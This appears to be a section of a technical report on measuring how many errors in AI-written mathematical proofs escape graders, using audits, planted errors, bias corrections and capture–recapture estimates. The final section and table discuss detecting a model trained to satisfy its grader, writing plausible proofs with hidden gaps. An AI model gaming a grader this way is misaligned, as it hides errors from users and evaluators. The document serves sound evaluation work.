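The most direct method is to draw a random sample of the accepted proofs and have stronger referees check them. These could be specialists who have several days for each proof instead of an hour. If they find w wrong proofs among n, then

share of accepted proofs that are wrong ≈ w / n

undetected errors as a share of all solutions ≈ pass rate × w / n

Suppose reviewers find that 5 of 50 accepted proofs are wrong. The estimated error rate among accepted proofs is then 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 21%. If the grader accepted 80% of all solutions, about 8 in every 100 solutions are undetected errors, though the true number could be anywhere from 3 to 17.

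The stronger referees should also check the rejected proofs, because some may be correct. If 90% of the rejected proofs are wrong, the grader caught 18 wrong solutions in every 100. Together with the 8 it missed, that gives an error rate of 26% and a detection rate of 18/26, or 69%. But the uncertainty in the audit alone means the detection rate could be anywhere from 51% to 84%.

A sample of 50 is therefore too small for most comparisons. The next table shows how many accepted proofs per model the evaluator has to audit to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level.

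| Wrong among accepted proofs, first model | Wrong among accepted proofs, second model | Proofs to audit for each model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | about 60 |
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 10% | 15% | about 680 |
| 10% | 5% | about 430 |

A batch of ten problems, like First Proof's, is too small to reveal differences of this size. QEDBench's experts spent roughly 45 minutes on each proof. At that pace, auditing 200 proofs by each of two models would take about 300 hours, and a check stronger than ordinary grading would take longer.

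The evaluator can save time by auditing a larger share of the suspicious proofs and weighting the results to correct for it. Suppose model graders disagree about 100 of 500 accepted proofs and agree on the other 400. The referees audit 50 from each group and find 15 wrong proofs in the first and 1 in the second. The estimated total is 100 × 15/50 + 400 × 1/50 = 38, or 7.6% of the accepted proofs. But each wrong proof found in the second group adds eight to the estimate, so if the referees had missed the one there, the estimate would have been 30.

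The auditors will miss some errors too, and an error that got past one grader is likely to be harder to find. If they catch 70% of the wrong proofs in the sample and report that 10% of the sample is wrong, the true figure is about 14%. Missed errors can also distort a comparison between models. Suppose 10% of the accepted proofs are wrong for both models, but the auditors catch 80% of the older model's errors and 50% of the newer model's. The auditors will report error rates of 8% and 5%, and the newer model will appear to have improved when it hasn't.

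Auditors may also trust a proof more if they know it passed an earlier check. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of models that recommend products and films, the labelling form showed people the model judge's verdict, which could have biased their labels towards it. An evaluator can avoid this by mixing accepted and rejected proofs and hiding the earlier verdicts.

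*One-Sided Verification* describes an informal audit of 11 OpenAI preprints. Its error-finding system found mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had missed in every preprint. This suggests that a stronger check can find errors that remain after a developer's own review. Some of the mistakes may be easy to repair, so the 11 main results are not necessarily all false. The preprints were also not a random sample of model-written proofs.

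### Planting errors to test the grader

Seeded errors measure the grader's detection rate directly. The evaluator takes proofs that are known to be correct, plants mistakes in some of them and mixes them with the models' own proofs. Then

d ≈ planted errors found / planted errors

If referees find 30 of 40 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 75%, with a 95% interval from about 60% to 86%. Suppose they also find 15 wrong proofs among the model's own proofs. If natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the model wrote about 15/0.75 = 20 wrong proofs, and the referees missed about 5.

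This method is especially useful for testing human experts, because the evaluator already knows the answer and doesn't have to rely on the experts' verdicts.

Trojan-Bench, the October 2026 dataset from *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, has 48 solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems. The solutions contain 71 planted errors in total, and some contain several. The main results measure how closely graders' marks agree with experts' marks, on a scale where 1 means identical marks and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two experts scored 0.76 against each other. Every model scored below 0.70 when given a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best score without them was 0.53.

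These results are only indirect evidence of detection. With the reference material, GPT-5 gave about 1.0 points too many out of 7 on average, and GPT-4o gave 3.1 too many. Missed errors could explain this, because a grader doesn't deduct points for an error it overlooked. But a grader can also find an error and deduct too little, or overlook it and deduct points for a sound step. To calculate a detection rate, someone would have to check whether each grader's comments identify the planted error.

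Without the reference material, two versions each of Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash all graded too harshly, by 0.4 to 2.8 points. Surprisingly, five of the six graded too generously with it. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation*, by contrast, models were too generous without such material and usually became more accurate with it. The difference may be because the proofs in Trojan-Bench are altered copies of the reference solutions, so a grader that compares the two texts may see a close match and overlook the altered step. Natural errors rarely appear in a text that is otherwise almost identical to the reference.

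Software engineers have had similar trouble with planted bugs. Briand, El Emam and colleagues, in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, trace the method to Mills, who planted defects in programs before testing them. They also cite an objection by Musa and colleagues that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. In the example above, if the referees catch 75% of planted errors but only 50% of natural ones, the model wrote 30 wrong proofs rather than the estimated 20, and the referees missed 15 rather than 5.

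The difficulty of finding planted errors also depends on who plants them. Models' grades matched the correct grades somewhat more closely when Claude Opus 4.6 had planted the errors than when people had (by 0.07 on the same scale). Testing a grader on automatically planted errors may therefore overstate its detection rate.

An evaluator can reuse natural errors instead of planting them. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 mathematical papers that their authors had later corrected, with 109 known errors. It also compiled 24 errors that referees had found in 13 of First Proof's second-batch solutions. But somebody had already found each of these errors, so a detection rate measured on them is probably still too high for errors that nobody has found. Some of the errors may also not be fatal, since one team described its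 corrections as minor.

Planted errors are more reliable for comparing how easy two models' proofs are to check. The evaluator can plant the same kinds of mistakes in correct proofs by both models. If referees find fewer of them in the newer model's proofs, its writing is harder to check. If they find just as many in both models' proofs, but an audit shows that they miss more of the newer model's own errors, those errors are subtler.

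### Correcting the score for an imperfect grader

Once the evaluator has estimated d and f, a cheap grader can mark a much larger set of proofs, and the evaluator can correct the result. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. It is the basic formula for the pass rate solved for the error rate, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form:

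e ≈ (share flagged − f) / (d − f)

Suppose a grader flags 20% of a model's proofs as wrong, catches 60% of wrong proofs and rejects 5% of correct ones. The estimated error rate is (0.20 − 0.05)/(0.60 − 0.05), or about 27%. In every 100 proofs, the grader catches about 16 of the 27 wrong ones and wrongly rejects about 4 of the 73 correct ones, for a total of 20 flagged. The other 11 wrong proofs go undetected and make up about 14% of the 80 it accepts.

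All three inputs are estimates, so the result is less certain than it looks. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to combine their uncertainties. Suppose the grader marks n proofs and flags a share s. If the evaluator estimated d from m₁ proofs known to be wrong and f from m₂ known to be correct, the standard error is roughly

√( s(1 − s)/n + e² d(1 − d)/m₁ + (1 − e)² f(1 − f)/m₂ ) / (d − f)

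With 400 proofs to mark and 100 proofs of each known kind, the estimate of 27% has a 95% interval from about 17% to 38%. Even if the grader marked unlimited new proofs, the evaluator would need about 440 proofs with known verdicts to make the interval 10 percentage points wide.

Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 are enough for an interval that narrow. In that example, however, the grader accepts 30% of the solutions and would accept 30% even if all were wrong, so the estimated accuracy is zero. The interval is narrow partly because it can't extend below zero. They also suggest checking about ten known solutions of each kind first, then choosing the rest according to which kind contributes more uncertainty.

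The correction fails when the judge flags almost nothing. *Catching One in Five* describes a batch in which the model judge flagged no faults, although human reviewers confirmed 23. The formula then gives an error rate of zero or less, whatever the judge's detection rate. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, three of four corrected rates for film recommendations fell below zero because one of the judge's two accuracy figures was estimated from only three labelled items.

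A more serious problem for comparing models is that the grader's accuracy may change from one set of proofs to another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers raise similar points, and assumes that the judge is equally accurate across all 65,704 pairs of comments. Comparing an older and a newer model this way would require assuming that d is the same for both, but whether it is the same is what the evaluator wants to find out.

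Suppose the evaluator finds that the grader catches 90% of the older model's incorrect proofs, and assumes the same detection rate for the newer model. The grader never rejects a correct proof, and it flags 36% of the older model's proofs and 10% of the newer model's. Dividing by 90% gives estimated error rates of 40% and 11%. But if the grader catches only 25% of the newer model's incorrect proofs, that model's error rate is also 40%. The evaluator would then report a large improvement when there was none, and would estimate that about 1 in every 100 of the newer model's proofs has an undetected error, when 30 do.

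*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* demonstrates the problem with real models, using answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. In biology, the difference d − f for one judge was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. In mathematics, the same judge had values of 0.40 and 0.52, a gap that chance could explain. One biology comparison applied the same correction to both models and ranked the less accurate one higher with high confidence. In simulations with a weak judge, the corrected comparison was worse than the uncorrected one when the difference between the models was large enough.

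The remedy is to measure d and f separately for each model, which requires expert verdicts on proofs by both. With those verdicts, the evaluator can also use a more stable estimate, a version of a method called prediction-powered inference:

share correct ≈ share correct in the expert sample + λ × (pass rate overall − pass rate in the sample)

Suppose experts find 73 correct proofs in a random sample of 100. The grader accepted 82 of them but only 80% of the model's proofs overall, so the sample was probably slightly better than average. If λ is 0.5, the estimate falls from 73% to 72%. The evaluator chooses λ according to how closely the grader's verdicts match the experts'. A poor grader therefore has little effect on this estimate, though it can make the Rogan–Gladen estimate vary widely. Lee and colleagues point out that methods of this kind can be biased if the proofs the experts check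 differ from the rest, so the evaluator has to draw the sample at random from the proofs being evaluated.

### Comparing what two referees found

Two referees who read the same proofs independently can also provide an estimate of what both missed, even if nobody knows the true number of errors. Polya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, derived it for misprints in a book. If one reader finds A errors, the other finds B, and C of them are the same, then

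total ≈ A × B / C

missed by both ≈ (A − C) × (B − C) / C

Suppose the first referee finds 12 errors and the second finds 10, 6 of which the first also found. The second referee found half of the errors that the first found, which suggests that the second catches about half of all errors. If 10 errors are about half, the total is about 20. Together the two referees found 16 different errors, so they missed about 4.

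Ecologists use the same formula to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them and count the marked ones in a second catch, so statisticians call the method capture–recapture.

With so few errors, a small change in the overlap greatly changes the estimate. If the referees had 5 errors in common instead of 6, the estimate of missed errors would rise from 4 to 7. With 7 in common, it would fall to about 2. If they had none in common, the formula would give no answer. Cut-the-Knot's *Proofreading Example* reports that a reader of Polya's article pointed this out.

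The evaluator also has to confirm that each reported error is real. If 2 of the first referee's 12 reported errors are false alarms, the estimated total falls from 20 to about 17. To estimate the share of proofs that are wrong, the evaluator should count wrong proofs instead of individual errors, because one proof can contain several errors.

The formula works only if all errors are about equally easy to find. Tierney (1983) warned in *The hazards of optimal proofreading* that conclusions from a proofreading model with a single detection probability can be extremely misleading when some misprints are harder to find than others. Suppose a set of proofs contains 12 conspicuous errors, each with a 90% chance of being found by a given referee, and 20 subtle ones, each with a 10% chance. On average, two referees would find about 13 errors each, and about 10 of those would be the same.

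| | Estimate from two referees | True number |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in all | about 17 | 32 |
| Missed by both | about 1 | about 16 |

The referees in this example never influence each other, but the estimate is still too low because most of the errors they find are obvious, so their lists overlap heavily. If a newer model makes mostly subtle errors, capture–recapture could hide the change that the evaluator is looking for. The estimate can also be too high. If one referee concentrates on the algebra and the other on the analysis, their lists will have little in common.

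Software engineers have tested capture–recapture on documents with known defects. Briand and colleagues used inspections at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, where professionals searched requirements documents, including one for a cash machine with 29 defects and one for a parking garage with 27. The estimates tended to be too low, especially with fewer than four inspectors. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also explain that the method underestimates because inspections don't fully meet its assumptions.

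For four or more inspectors, Briand and colleagues recommend a method that allows some defects to be harder to find than others, called the jackknife estimator. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, report that most later evaluations came to the same recommendation. In its simplest version, with k inspectors,

total ≈ errors found by anyone + (k − 1)/k × errors found by exactly one inspector

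An error that only one inspector found is probably hard to find, so a large number of these suggests that more remain. Four referees checking for the same 12 conspicuous and 20 subtle errors would find about 19 on average, including 6 that only one referee found. The jackknife estimate of the total is about 23, which implies that they missed 4 errors, but they actually missed 13. This estimate is better than the two-referee estimate but still far too low.

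First Proof's second batch had fewer than the four referees per solution that Briand and colleagues consider necessary. The referees also discussed the solutions, and once one referee has told another about an error, they can no longer both find it independently. An evaluator therefore has to use reports that the referees wrote before any discussion. Model graders are much cheaper to run in large numbers, but models with similar training may miss the same errors, which would also make the estimate too low.

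If ordinary referees and an audit cover the same proofs, the evaluator can compare the two estimates of how many errors the referees missed. Suppose the evaluator estimates by capture–recapture that the referees missed 4 errors, but the audit finds 12 that they missed. Then many of the errors must be of a kind that ordinary referees tend to miss. If this gap is wider for the newer model, its errors probably vary more in difficulty, with more of them hard to find.

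### Plotting errors found against time spent

In most benchmarks, each proof is read only once, for a limited time, so a low error count could mean that the proofs contain few errors or that their errors take long to find. The evaluator can learn more by recording when referees find each error. The next table compares an older model, whose proofs contain 32 errors, with two possible newer ones, whose proofs contain 16 and 32. Each hour, referees find half of the remaining errors in the first two models' proofs, but only a quarter of those in the third's.

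| Errors found after | Older model | Newer model with half as many errors | Newer model with errors that are harder to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 hours | 24 | 12 | 14 |
| 4 hours | 30 | 15 | 22 |
| 8 hours | 32 | 16 | 29 |

After one hour, referees have found 8 errors in each newer model's proofs, half as many as in the older model's. After eight hours, the second model's total has levelled off at 16, while the third model's is nearly as high as the older model's. A low early count suggests fewer errors if the total soon levels off, but errors that are harder to find if it keeps rising.

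If each remaining error is equally likely to turn up in any hour, the first two hours are enough for an estimate. When referees find a errors in the first hour and b new ones in the second,

total ≈ a² / (a − b)

For the third model, a is 8 and b is 6, so the total is 64/2 = 32. In *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, Briand, El Emam and Freimut compare capture–recapture with a method that fits a curve to inspection results.

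Errors of unequal difficulty again make the estimate too low. With 12 conspicuous and 20 subtle errors, and the same chances as before of finding each kind in an hour, referees would find about 13 errors in the first hour and 3 in the second. The formula would again suggest about 17 errors instead of 32. A third hour could reveal the underestimate, because referees would find nearly two new errors on average, whereas they would find fewer than one if the total were really 17. The evaluator should therefore have referees continue well past the point where the curve first seems to flatten, at least for a sample of the proofs.

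Barkallah and colleagues measured effort in model readings instead of hours. They had GPT-5.4 mini check each proof up to eight times and counted an error as found if any reading identified it. After eight readings, the model had found about 90% of the wrong steps in olympiad-level proofs, but only about 60% of the known errors in the research papers. For the papers, they counted a reading as correct if the model named the right lemma or theorem, even if its objection was wrong. The share of errors it identified for the right reason could therefore be lower than 60%.

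A flat curve can also mean that the grading method has reached its limit. On the First Proof solutions, GPT-5.5 found 54% of the known errors in a single reading, and further readings added almost nothing. Barkallah and colleagues then had the model rewrite each proof as short, self-contained pieces and check each piece separately. With this method, it found 66% of the known errors in one reading and 71% with repeated readings. An evaluator who treated the first curve as complete would have concluded that the proofs contained about 13 errors instead of at least 24.

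*One-Sided Verification* shows a similar limit for repeated votes on whether a whole solution is correct. Adding votes caught more invalid solutions at first, but the number caught then levelled off, whatever cap the evaluators set on false rejections. An evaluator should therefore vary the method of checking as well as the time spent on it. For example, one human referee could read the proof from start to finish, another could look up every cited theorem and a third could search for counterexamples.

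More effort also produces more false alarms, so someone has to confirm each error before adding it to the curve. Confirming an error is often easier than finding it. In *One-Sided Verification*, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.68 when judging a whole solution and 0.90 when judging whether a specific proposed error was fatal, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model could therefore propose possible errors for experts to judge, although the experts would then see only errors that the model could suggest.

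### Reading the results together

From the audit, the evaluator can estimate each model's error rate, detection rate and number of undetected errors. Planted errors, pairs of referees and detection curves help the evaluator judge whether the audit itself missed many errors. A change counts as evidence only if it is larger than the uncertainty in the estimates, and with a few dozen proofs it often won't be.

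The evaluator should have both models attempt an easier and a harder set of problems, to separate a change in the models from a change in the problems. If referees catch 80% of each model's errors on the easier set and 50% on the harder one, the difference in problems explains the drop. If they catch a smaller share of the newer model's errors on the same set, the problems alone can't explain the difference.

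A rise in subtle errors doesn't prove that the newer model has learned to satisfy graders. Their share also rises when developers remove obvious errors. The number of subtle errors can rise too, even without optimisation for plausibility, if a more capable model writes a nearly complete proof with one hidden gap where the older model's proof obviously failed.

Comparing several graders is more informative. If a developer trained the newer model against one model grader, that grader's detection rate should fall more than those of human referees and other developers' graders. Harder problems should lower the detection rate for all of them. Outside evaluators often don't know which grader a developer used, so the developer may have to run this test. Even a clear result would be weaker evidence than an experiment that varies only the reward.

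In the table below, the first four rows apply when both models attempt the same problems.

| Error rate e | Detection rate d | Undetected errors per 100 solutions | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| falls | stays the same | fall | Correctness improved |
| falls | falls | fall or stay level | Correctness improved, and the remaining errors are harder to find |
| falls | falls | rise | Correctness improved, but detectability fell so much that users face more hidden errors |
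| stays the same | falls | rise | Detectability fell without any gain in correctness |
| rises for both models on the harder set | falls for both models and all graders on the harder set | rise for both models on the harder set | The problems became harder |
| stays the same, or falls much less than the training grader's scores suggest | falls for the newer model on the same problems, most of all for the grader used in training | rise, with more subtle errors than before | The newer model was probably optimised for plausibility |
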